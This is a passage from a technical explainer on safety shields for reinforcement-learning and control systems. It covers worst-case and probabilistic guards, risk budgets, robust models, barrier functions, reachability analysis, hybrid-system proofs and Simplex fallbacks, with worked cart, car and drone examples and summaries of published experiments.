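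In the cart's table, four states have no permitted action. For instance, at the edge with speed 2, the cart can choose speed 1, 2 or 3, and each would take it over the edge. The proof shows that a guarded cart never enters such a state from a safe one. The cart can still be in one if it started there, if someone switched the guard on too late, or if something happened that the world model leaves out.

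The guard needs a fallback for these cases. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action still available. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses the second option and allows only the actions with the lowest computed risk.

This works if the risks differ. The cart with two free cells and speed 3 is certain to fall, so all its actions carry the same risk of falling, but they are not equally bad. It goes over at once at speed 3 if it holds its speed, or one step later at speed 1 if it brakes twice. The specification "never fall" does not distinguish these outcomes, so the designer has to add a ranking of harms, or at least a rule such as "brake when nothing is permitted".

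If the system has to start in a dangerous state, no guard can meet the specification. This happens when the wind can push a standing cart, because every state is then dangerous. It is useful to learn this from a computation before anyone builds the cart. Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement, if possible. The designer could also improve the machine, for example by giving the cart brakes that hold in the wind.

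### What the computation costs

The *game graph* has a point for each state and an arrow for each possible move between states. For every state, the program keeps a count of the actions it has not yet ruled out. When it finds that a state is dangerous, it follows the arrows into that state backwards and rules out the actions they belong to. A state whose count reaches zero is dangerous too. In state (2, 3), for example, the fall rules out speed 3, and the discovery that (0, 2) is dangerous rules out speed 2. The program follows each arrow only once, so the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

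The cart's graph has 110 arrows, so the computation is trivial. But the number of states multiplies with every feature the model includes. The tank model distinguishes 100 water levels and six valve situations, which makes 600 combinations. The game has two more states, one for a violated specification and one for a violated model, for a total of 602. Adding one yes-or-no feature to the cart's model, such as whether the track is wet, doubles its 44 states to 88. With 25 such features, it would have about 1.5 billion.

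Combining several systems that act side by side also multiplies the number of states, as with the ten machines and their ten million joint states. Ramadge and Wonham noted in 1989 that the time their synthesis takes grows moderately with the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts.

The main remedy, as in the traffic-light table, is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. A drone's guard can omit the temperature and the drone's destination, even though the policy may need both. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Choosing what to leave out also takes judgement, because a guard that doesn't account for whether the track is wet will allow speeds that are fatal in the rain.

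A program can also avoid listing the states one by one. The formula *v*′(*v*′ + 1)/2 ≤ *d* describes the cart's limits on a track of any length, whereas a table for a million free cells would need four million rows. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes software that still works state by state and is therefore restricted to small state spaces. Its developers plan to add methods that handle whole groups of states at once. Positions and speeds that vary continuously need different techniques.

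### Experiments

The computation was already quick for small worlds when Alshiekh and colleagues published their experiments in 2018. They used an ordinary desktop computer and compared guarded with unguarded learning in simulated tasks:

| Task | What the guard had to prevent | Time to compute the guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a grid of 9 × 9 or 15 × 9 cells | Crashes into walls or, in the larger grid, a moving obstacle | Under 2 seconds | In the small grid, only unguarded robots ever had a negative total reward |
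| Car driving around a block | Crashes into walls | 2 seconds | The unguarded car still crashed at the end of training; the guarded car never did |
| Hot-water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both learned the best policy, the guarded system much sooner |
| Maze with a ghost, like the game Pac-Man | Collisions with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The guarded player cleared the maze from the first game |

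The guarded robots did not crash, as the proof predicts if the model fits the simulation. The experiments also measured learning speed, which depended on the details of the guard. In some versions, the robot ranked its three preferred moves, and the guard carried out the first safe one. In the larger grid, the robot found the shortest route only with this ranking and without a penalty for forbidden choices. The other guarded robots were just as safe but settled on a worse route.

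In an earlier version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested a guard on the Atari game *Seaquest*. The player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, but may not surface early unless it has rescued a diver. The guard prevented all violations and left the learner's performance unchanged. The learner received only the screen image, while the guard got the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A guard for a real submarine would have to rely on the submarine's instruments for these values.

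Könighofer and colleagues tested the game-against-an-opponent approach on a delivery drone whose guard treats a second drone as an attacker. The proof holds for anything the second drone does within the model. The guarded drone also learned faster, but this is weaker evidence because its guard came with a description of the second drone's possible moves, while the unguarded learner had to discover them by colliding.

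*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar test, in which a system had to reach a goal without letting an opponent catch it. The guarded system soon learned to reach the goal and kept away from the opponent throughout. The unguarded system never caught up, as the unguarded drone eventually did, and the opponent was still catching it regularly when training ended.

That opponent followed a fixed patrol route, but the guard's model allowed it to move as a pursuer would, so the guard also blocked moves that would have been unsafe only against a pursuer. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the environment this way may be overly conservative, because it gives a very unlikely outcome the same weight as a common one.

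## What can be guaranteed when the outcome of an action is uncertain?

If a gust of wind can push a standing cart, the worst-case computation marks every state as dangerous, however rare such gusts are, and the designer has no guard to use. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and motors, which seldom fail but can cause a disaster when they do. A model is too optimistic if it assumes they never fail, and too pessimistic to be useful if it assumes they always do. The designer can instead estimate how often such events happen and limit the probability of harm.

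### Computing the risk

Suppose that each time the cart stands still for a step, a gust pushes it forward one cell with probability 0.01. The cart's world model is then a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It lists the states, the actions available in each state and, for every state *s* and action *a*, the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s*′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For now, we assume the guard has the exact probabilities and the exact current state.

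Let *x*ₕ(*s*) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps from *s*, if the system acts as safely as it can. It equals 1 if *s* is unsafe. For every other state, *x*₀(*s*) = 0 and

*x*ₕ(*s*) = the minimum over all actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *x*ₕ₋₁(*s*′), summed over all *s*′.

At the edge, the cart can only stand still and hope. Its risk is 0.01 for one step, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199 for two steps and about 0.18 for 20 steps. Further back, it takes more than one gust to push the cart over:

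| Free cells in front of a standing cart | Lowest risk of falling within 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.1% |

The guard allows an action if the risk is at most ε, assuming the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. With ε = 0.05, a cart with one free cell may stay where it is but may not move to the edge, because its risk over the remaining 19 steps would be 17.4 percent.

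The calculation needs a limited number of steps, called the *horizon*. Without this limit, the risk would be 100 percent everywhere, since enough gusts will eventually push the cart over from any distance. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

One test of this guard used a delivery drone that had to avoid buildings in the wind. In each cell, the wind had a 5 percent chance of displacing the drone. The horizon was 20 steps, and ε was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unguarded drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where it was fairly likely to hit a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around them, which lowered its final reward.

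A lower ε led to fewer collisions during training, as expected. The two guards that allowed some risk also led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no guard or the guard with ε = 0. They removed the most dangerous routes from the search but left the drone most of its freedom.

A fixed threshold can leave a system with no permitted action, as happens to the cart at the edge, where even the lowest risk exceeds 5 percent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action with the safest one available. Its guard allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the guard always allows the safest action and any other that is at most twice as risky. But if the safest action carries no risk, the guard forbids every action that carries any risk.

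### How permitted risks add up

In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a system makes four choices in a row. Each time, action A is harmless and action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total risk to 0.1.

At the first choice, the guard allows B, because the total risk is 10 percent if the system picks A afterward. If the system survives, the same calculation gives 10 percent again, so the guard allows B at every choice. A policy that always picks B has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. With 20 choices, the total would be 88 percent.

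The induction used for the worst-case guard doesn't work for the probabilistic guard. The worst-case guard allows no risk at any step, so the total risk is zero. The probabilistic guard only ensures that after each step there is a continuation with at most 10 percent risk. The system doesn't have to follow that continuation, so the total risk can exceed 10 percent.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the flaw but still prefer this guard. One alternative, forbidding B altogether, works in this example but generally leads to situations where every action is forbidden. Another is to forbid B once the system has used it. They object that such guards tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict a system because of risks it has already taken without harm.

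Past risk matters to an operator who has promised that at most one flight in ten will end in a crash, because flights that crashed early count toward that limit. A guard that ignores past risk therefore cannot guarantee the limit, even though past risk is irrelevant to a single drone that is still in the air.

### Remembering the risk already taken

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no guard can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that respects it. This holds even for guards that remember past risk.

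Suppose a coin toss sends the cart to a left or a right junction, each with one safe track and one that ends in a certain crash, and the probability of a crash may not exceed 50 percent. A policy that picks the fatal track at only one junction stays within the limit, but a policy that picks it at both does not. When the cart is at the left junction and the policy picks the fatal track, the guard has no information about what the policy would have done at the right one. If the guard blocks the choice, it may be interfering with an acceptable policy. If it allows fatal choices at both junctions, the risk of a crash can reach 100 percent.

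Heck and colleagues offer two compromises. Their *optimistic* guard adds up the extra risk of each choice so far, weighted by the probability of reaching it, and assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. In the example with four choices, the first B adds 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and exceed the limit, so the guard blocks it. But at the junctions, this guard allows both crashes, because each adds only 0.5. The *pessimistic* guard assumes the worst about every path not taken. It always enforces the limit, but in the experiments it allowed no more than a worst-case guard.

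A third type, the *saturated* guard, fixes in advance which policies may use the available risk. For example, it may allow the fatal track at the left junction but never at the right. It enforces the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that limit. Unlike in the worst-case setting, there are usually many such guards, so two teams with the same model and specification may end up with different ones.

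Heck and colleagues approximate saturated guards by going through recorded choices one by one and allowing each if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because allowing a useless choice early can use up risk and leave too little for a useful one later. The guard can also grow during operation, but only between runs, because changing its rules mid-run could allow unsafe policies.

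In one test, a delivery drone followed a policy that ignored safety, and the limit was 20 percent:

| Guard | Risk of reaching an unsafe state | Share of the policy's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Worst-case guard | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed margin above the lowest possible risk | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Built from recorded choices, ignoring history | 5.4% | 24% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 54% |
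| Built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 66% |

The fixed-margin guard, which is related to Jansen and colleagues' method, failed to enforce the limit here, and Heck and colleagues prove that guards of this kind do not guarantee safety in general. It did better in the same model with a policy that chose at random, allowing 84 percent of the choices at a risk of 5 percent. The guards built with full history allowed 72 percent, the same as the worst-case guard. The full-history guards are reliably safe, but they can still be much stricter than necessary.

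### A risk budget as part of the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk budget *q* to the state. Along with an action, the policy must choose a budget *b*(*s*′) for each possible next state, subject to

Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*′) ≤ *q*.

No state may receive a budget below its lowest possible risk, so an unsafe state always needs a budget of 1. In the example with four choices, the system starts with *q* = 0.1. If it picks B, the unsafe outcome uses up 0.1 × 1, which is the whole budget, so if the system survives, it must pick A from then on. If it picks A first, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

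This also resolves the problem of the two junctions. Before the coin toss, the policy might assign a budget of 1 to the left junction and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The guard then has a limit on what the policy may do even at the junction the cart doesn't reach. Heck and colleagues' impossibility proof does not apply, because it concerns guards whose only information is the path taken and the policy's choices along it.

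The average budget can never rise, and every unsafe state has a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed the initial budget, however long the run. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this guard gets as much reward as any policy that respects the limit. This requires knowing the exact lowest risk of each state. If the program can only approximate these risks, it must use upper bounds, because an underestimate could let the system take too much risk.

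They tested the method on small simulated tasks, the largest with just over 100,000 states, using risk limits between 0.1 and 5 percent. The guarded system respected the limits throughout training and earned more reward than either of two standard methods that learn to satisfy a constraint. It had to learn to choose budgets as well as actions, and it learned more slowly than an unguarded system, especially where the direct route led past lava.

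### When the probabilities are unknown

So far, the designer has known that a gust comes in 1 percent of steps. In practice, someone has to estimate this rate. If 10 gusts occur in 1,000 steps, the best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could well be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a probability, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 1.83 percent.

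At a gust rate of 1 percent, a cart with one free cell has a 1.7 percent risk of falling within 20 steps. At 1.83 percent, the risk is about 5.1 percent, so a guard with ε = 0.05 would no longer classify the position as safe. With 100 gusts in 10,000 steps, the top of the range drops to 1.2 percent and the risk at that rate to 2.4 percent.

A *robust MDP* replaces each probability with a set of possible values, such as this range. The analysis assumes the worst values in these sets, much as a safety game assumes that the environment picks the worst outcome. The guarantee holds only if every range contains its true value. With 1,000 possible transitions and 95 percent confidence in each range, about 50 ranges could be wrong. To be 95 percent confident in the whole model, the designer needs 99.995 percent confidence in each range, which makes the ranges wider.

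*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines these sets with a risk budget. The average budget after an action must not exceed the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the set. The paper proves that every policy this guard allows respects the limit under all probabilities in the set, and that no policy that does so can earn more reward than the best one the guard allows.

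The optimality result requires the program to compute the worst-case risks exactly; otherwise some reward may be lost. If the guard uses a simplified state, each simplified history must also correspond to only one real history. The result is relative to the set, so with little data the guard may forbid much that is safe. It approaches the best guard for the real system only as the data grow.

Data alone cannot prove that an event is impossible. Gusts may still be possible even if none occurs in 1,000 steps. The designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that can.

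In the experiments, a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no guard could meet the limit. With more samples, the robust guards met it, and their rewards approached those of a guard given the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds. That is too few to verify a small risk, so the main evidence for the robust guards is the proof.

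Sometimes there is no simulator, only a fixed set of old records. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a guard from such records, assuming that the unsafe states and possible transitions are known. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / (2*N*)) around an estimate from *N* samples, where δ is the accepted chance of error. For 1,000 steps and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The gust rate could then be as high as 5.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent under Clopper–Pearson.

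In most of Galesloot and colleagues' tests, the guard prevented unsafe policies from being computed and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce. However, they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable. As in the example with four choices, the total risk can therefore exceed the limit even if all the guard's ranges are right.

### Learning a way back to safety

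*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies: a *task policy* that pursues the reward and a *backup policy* that learns only to avoid unsafe states. At step *t*, the guard allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy forever is below a threshold εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the overall limit ε.

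The simplest way to meet this condition is to divide ε equally among the steps. In the example with four choices, each step gets 2.5 percent, so the guard never allows B. With a risk budget in the state, the guard would allow B once. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal shares are typically too conservative, and they also describe a version that carries unused risk forward.

They state a theorem that the total risk stays within ε for any task policy, as long as the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. Their proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose ε is 10 percent, split into a threshold of 5 percent for each of two steps. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 9 percent, so the guard gives it to the backup policy. If the task policy then picks an action with a 4 percent risk, the guard allows it, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91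 × 0.04, or about 12.6 percent. The theorem holds if the backup policy's initial risk and all the thresholds add up to no more than ε.

How much the guarantee is worth also depends on how the guard learns the risks. RECREG has three modes:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the guard computes the risks, and the guarantee applies from the first step of training.
- If the guard estimates the probabilities from experience, the guarantee applies with high confidence once the system has tried every action in every state often enough. For a grid with 400 states and four actions, a horizon of 20 steps and an allowed error of 1 percent, the bound requires roughly a billion tries of each action in each state.
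- If the guard learns the risks directly, without a model, the proof covers only the limit of endless training in which the system keeps trying every action in every state.

The last two modes also assume that any excessive risk shows up within some finite horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the horizon until the system is as safe as desired, but that is a form of testing. In their experiments on small tasks, both modes with unknown probabilities nearly always reached the required level of safety, and the few misses were mostly in the larger state spaces. The experiments used far less data than the proof requires, so the results are evidence that the method works in those tasks, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to them.

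Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the mode with known probabilities with Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budget method:

| Task | Required probability of staying safe | RECREG: reward | RECREG: measured safety | Budget in the state: reward | Budget in the state: measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a media buffer filled | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Crossing a bridge over lava | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
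| Reaching coloured zones among bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small version of Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

The two values slightly below the requirement are within about one reported margin of error of it. RECREG earned more than the budget method in every task, even though the budget method allows the best policy that respects the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the budget method's larger set of choices, which makes good policies harder to find. A less permissive guard can therefore produce better results if it is easier to learn with.

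They also tried RECREG on the Atari game *Seaquest*, using a neural network that learned to predict the game from screen images. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG got more reward than the methods they compared it with and had a low violation rate. But the guard allowed a risk of up to 1 percent at every step, and an episode could last 27,000 steps. Over that many steps the thresholds add up to far more than 1, so the theorem gives no limit on the total risk in this case.

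## How are the limits computed for vehicles and other continuous systems?

The backward computation in the earlier example went through the cart's 44 states one by one. A real car can be at any distance from an obstacle and travel at any speed, so it has infinitely many states. An engineer can divide each quantity into intervals and treat each cell of the resulting grid as one state. With 100 intervals per quantity, two quantities give 10,000 cells, but six give a trillion. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) adds that such grids give no rigorous guarantee for the continuous system and cannot cover an unbounded space.

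The alternative is to describe the safe set by a formula and prove that the permitted controls never lead out of it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that computing the most permissive guard is undecidable for continuous systems in general, meaning no algorithm can do it for every system. Engineers therefore restrict themselves to simpler kinds of motion or accept guards that forbid more than necessary.

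### The braking rule

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle. It can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *B*, and its controller makes a new decision at least every *T* seconds. The current gap is *d* and the speed is *v*.

If the car brakes, it stops after *v*/*B* seconds. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*B*). The safe set therefore contains all states with *d* > *v*²/(2*B*).

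The car may accelerate only if it will still be in the safe set at the next decision. In *T* seconds of full acceleration, it covers *vT* + *AT*²/2 and reaches the speed *v* + *AT*. It then needs another (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) to stop. Expanding the square and adding the two distances gives the rule

*d* > *v*²/(2*B*) + (*A*/*B* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *vT*).

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) derives this rule for a car approaching a stop sign. For *v* = 20 m/s, *A* = 2 m/s², *B* = 5 m/s² and *T* = 0.1 s, the first term is 40 m. The second is 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 m, so the car needs a gap of more than 42.8 m. If the controller decided only once per second, the car would need 69.4 m. The second term grows with speed, so no fixed margin can replace it.

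The proof is the same induction as for the cart. Braking always keeps the car in the safe set, so the car always has a permitted action.

The safe set is also as large as possible. Kabra and colleagues formalise why, using the example of a train that must stop before the end of its authorised track. They compare a train that can only brake with a copy that can do anything, and show that the braking train always has at least as much track left, so if braking cannot stop the train in time, no other action can.

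The rule fails if the brakes are weaker than *B*, so Quesel and colleagues also prove a version that uses the weakest braking the car is sure to have. If that braking is 4 m/s², the car in the example needs 53 m. Fulton and Platzer treat disturbances the same way in *Safe AI for CPS*. They reject ignoring disturbances with a probability of only 5 percent, because these may still happen during a long drive.

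A designer can turn such a rule into a small number of state classes. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) does this for a cruise control that follows another car. It divides the plane of speeds and distances into four regions and permits fewer of the car's five actions (accelerate, cruise, decelerate, brake and stop) as the danger increases. In its example, a car travelling at 120 km/h approaches one travelling at a constant 50 km/h and must stay at least 10 m behind it. Braking at 6 m/s² to 50 km/h closes the gap by about 31.5 m, so the car has to start braking at least 41.5 m behind the other.

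### Barrier functions

The braking rule predicts where the car will be at the next decision, which is easy only if the equations of motion have a simple solution. A *barrier function* avoids the prediction. It assigns a number *h* to every state, with *h* ≥ 0 in the safe set and *h* < 0 outside it, and the guard limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*, where γ is a positive constant.

Under this condition, *h* can fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where it is large, but cannot fall at the edge, where it is zero. If the condition holds at every moment, *h* never drops below its starting value times e^(−γ*t*), so it never becomes negative.

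For the car, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*B*). The gap shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, the chosen acceleration. This gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*B*, and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ *B*(γ*h*/*v* − 1).

At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, *h* is 10. The car must then brake at 2.5 m/s² or more if γ = 1, but may hold its speed if γ = 2. At the edge of the safe set, it must brake at the full 5 m/s² for any value of γ.

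The guard then applies projection. If the policy asks for the acceleration *a*ₚ, the guard solves

minimise (*a* − *a*ₚ)² subject to *a* ≤ *B*(γ*h*/*v* − 1) and −*B* ≤ *a* ≤ *A*.

With γ = 1 in the example, a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² becomes braking at 2.5 m/s². A vehicle with several controls requires solving a larger problem of the same kind at every step. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this approach is often limited to systems in which the controls enter the equations of motion linearly. Otherwise the problem may be non-convex, and a solver can get stuck at a poor answer.

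The hard part is finding *h*. The gap alone would not work, because its rate of change, −*v*, doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the condition would not limit the control. If *h* assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s², the condition would require that braking at the edge, and a car that can brake only at 5 m/s² would have no permitted control there. Kochdumper and colleagues also list moving obstacles, noise and measurement errors as difficulties, and find that barrier functions are often quite conservative.

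Könighofer and colleagues make the same criticism of a method that allows only *affine* barrier functions, whose safe sets have straight edges. These functions are easy to compute but too restrictive. For a car with a top speed of 20 m/s and a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², the least restrictive straight-edged safe set is *d* ≥ 4*v*. It requires 80 m at top speed, where the car needs 40 m to stop, and 40 m at 10 m/s, where the car needs 10 m.

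The condition must also hold at every moment, but a computer updates the control only at intervals. Suppose γ = 20 and the car is 42 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Then *h* = 2 and the condition allows full acceleration. If the car accelerates for 0.1 s before the next update, it has 39.99 m left but needs 40.8 m to stop. The braking rule would have prevented this because it includes the delay *T*. To prevent it, a barrier-based guard needs a smaller γ or an extra margin.

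### Reachability analysis

A guard can also check only the current situation instead of using a general formula. For a vehicle, this means verifying the available actions as it drives. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, argues that verifying a driving policy in advance would require working out every possible traffic situation, and starting again after each change to the policy.

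A program computes the *reachable set*, which contains every state the vehicle could get into, given bounds on noise and measurement error. Suppose the car's sensors report a gap of 45 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 m and 1 m/s. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s, the gap will be between 41.9 and 44.1 m and the speed between 19.2 and 21.2 m/s. At 21.2 m/s the car needs 44.9 m to stop, but it may have only 41.9 m, so the guard forbids the acceleration even though the measured values satisfy the braking rule.

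For most systems the exact reachable set has a complicated shape, so the program encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger set called an *over-approximation*. If the larger set misses every obstacle, so does the real one, so the method is sound, but it is not fully permissive. In a small example from Kochdumper and colleagues, the enclosure leaves an uncertainty of 0.1 in one coordinate after one second, of which noise accounts for at most 0.01. The guard may therefore refuse an action that would clear the unsafe region by 0.05 in that direction.

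Kochdumper and colleagues compute one reachable set for all actions and keep track of which action leads to which part of it. The guard can then look for the closest action whose part stays clear of the obstacles under all possible noise. Earlier methods either recomputed the set after every correction, which is slow, or tried random actions, which often fails to find a safe one when there are many controls.

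The check covers only a limited time, so the motion it checks has to end in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The guard also needs a set of positions where other road users might be. If that set allows for every movement they could conceivably make, it soon covers the road. Krasowski warns that a poorly chosen specification may leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at an urban intersection.

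Reachability analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as the computation for the cart did. The Hamilton–Jacobi method does this for continuous motion, but it needs a grid of states. Kochdumper and colleagues object that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that make up the state, and that each unsafe region needs its own computation.

### Proofs about hybrid systems

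A car under computer control is a *hybrid system*. Its position and speed change continuously, while the controller changes the acceleration in jumps. *Differential dynamic logic* is a language for stating and proving claims about such systems. The claim for the car has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

It means that if the car starts in a state that meets the start condition, it is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. *A*, *B* and *T* can stay as symbols, so one proof covers every car. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) says that its proof for an automated-driving controller likewise covers infinitely many variants of the design.

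The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true before every round. For the car, it is *d* > *v*²/(2*B*). A theorem prover such as KeYmaera or its successor, KeYmaera X, checks each step of the induction. If the equations of motion have no simple solution, the prover can instead check that the motion at the edge of the safe set points inwards, much as a barrier function requires.

A failed proof can also help identify a missing condition. When Quesel and colleagues left out the condition for accelerating, the prover stopped at a formula that requires the stopping distance to fit into the remaining gap, which is nearly the condition they had left out. The prover also produced a counterexample in which a car is 23 units before the stop sign and has a speed of 986.

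Kabra and colleagues automate the search for such rules. The engineer writes down the possible actions, the equations of motion and the safety requirement, and leaves the conditions for each action blank. For the train, their program took 14 seconds to fill in the blanks, and KeYmaera X took 9 seconds to check the result. The program solved all eight test problems in under a minute each, and six of the solutions were as permissive as possible.

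One of these problems needs a fallback other than braking because the robot can't stop. It moves left or down through a corridor with a bend, and it can turn the corner safely only if it travels less than the corridor's width between two decisions.

These methods become too slow when there are many variables. The last step of a proof usually decides a formula about real numbers, and in the worst case the time this takes grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables n, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Kabra and colleagues solved one problem in 26 seconds by simplifying the formulas along the way; it would otherwise have run past 20 minutes. Quesel and colleagues advise replacing a realistic brake model, which adds five variables, with a simple range of possible braking strengths. An expert also often has to supply the invariant, since no algorithm can prove every true claim about hybrid systems.

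A correct proof can also be worthless if the model is wrong. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control whose model lets time pass only while the speed is within the limit. The prover accepts a controller that always accelerates, because in this model the car cannot exceed the limit whatever the controller does. The remedy is to also model speeds above the limit, then prove that the controller keeps the car from reaching them.

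### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* uses such a proof to limit a learning system's actions. KeYmaera X derives two tests from the proved model. The *controller monitor* checks whether an action is allowed under the proof, and the *model monitor* checks whether the latest movement agrees with the equations of motion. While the movement agrees with the equations, the learner may choose only allowed actions. When it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, which is why the method is called *justified speculative control*.

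Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe, even during learning, if the environment always behaves as modelled. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Training | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the guard | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
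| Without the guard | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The guard prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the guarded car lost the leader in 96 percent of cases. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unguarded car, but their figures contradict this. The guarded car followed the leader steadily in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for the unguarded car. The learning algorithm was very simple, so a more advanced one might perform better with the same guard.

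In a second test, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together in 5 percent of steps. The model does not allow for this, so the theorem no longer applies. The guarded policy still did well, crashing from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the unguarded one.

The freedom to do anything after a mismatch is the most questionable part of the method. Fulton and Platzer reason that there is no basis for restricting the learner with a model that has just failed. If the brakes have failed, for example, swerving may be better than any action allowed under the model. But the mismatch may also come from a small gust of wind, in which case braking is still sensible and the guard's protection is removed needlessly. One variant rewards the learner for returning to conditions the model describes. With disturbances in half of all steps, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

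In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe a more cautious approach, in which the guard has several models and permits only actions that are safe under every model the observations have not yet ruled out. Suppose a car's brakes achieve 5 m/s² on a dry road and 2.5 m/s² on a wet one. Until observations rule out the wet road, a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate only if it has a gap of at least 83.6 m. The guarantee holds only if one of the models is right.

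### What each method costs

| Method | What the engineer has to supply | What makes it too costly |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of cells | Equations of motion and a bounded space | Each further quantity multiplies the number of cells |
| Barrier function | A suitable function *h* | Finding *h*, above all with moving obstacles and weak controls |
| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion, and limits on noise and on other road users | The computation has to finish while the vehicle moves, and the sets grow with the horizon |
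| Hybrid-system proof | Equations of motion and often an invariant | Expert work, and arithmetic with many variables |

A proof takes the most work in advance, but afterwards the guard only evaluates a formula such as the braking rule. Reachability analysis adapts to situations nobody has listed, but needs a fast onboard computer. Barrier functions also take little computation to run, and they protect the system indefinitely when its surroundings are static.

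### A simple controller in reserve

In the *Simplex* arrangement, a complex, unverified controller normally drives, and a monitor replaces it with a fixed fallback, a simple, verified controller, while the fallback can still prevent an accident. For the car, the fallback brakes as hard as it can, and the monitor switches to it as soon as the gap no longer satisfies the braking rule. Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, the practice of supervising an untrusted system while it runs.

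In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe such a fallback for avoiding aircraft collisions, built from formally verified conditions. They were also applying the approach to a watchdog that keeps autonomous aircraft inside a test range. They warn that the learned policy and the fallback may interfere with each other, for example when the policy keeps attempting actions that the fallback blocks. This concern led them to study proofs about the neural network itself, which the next section covers.

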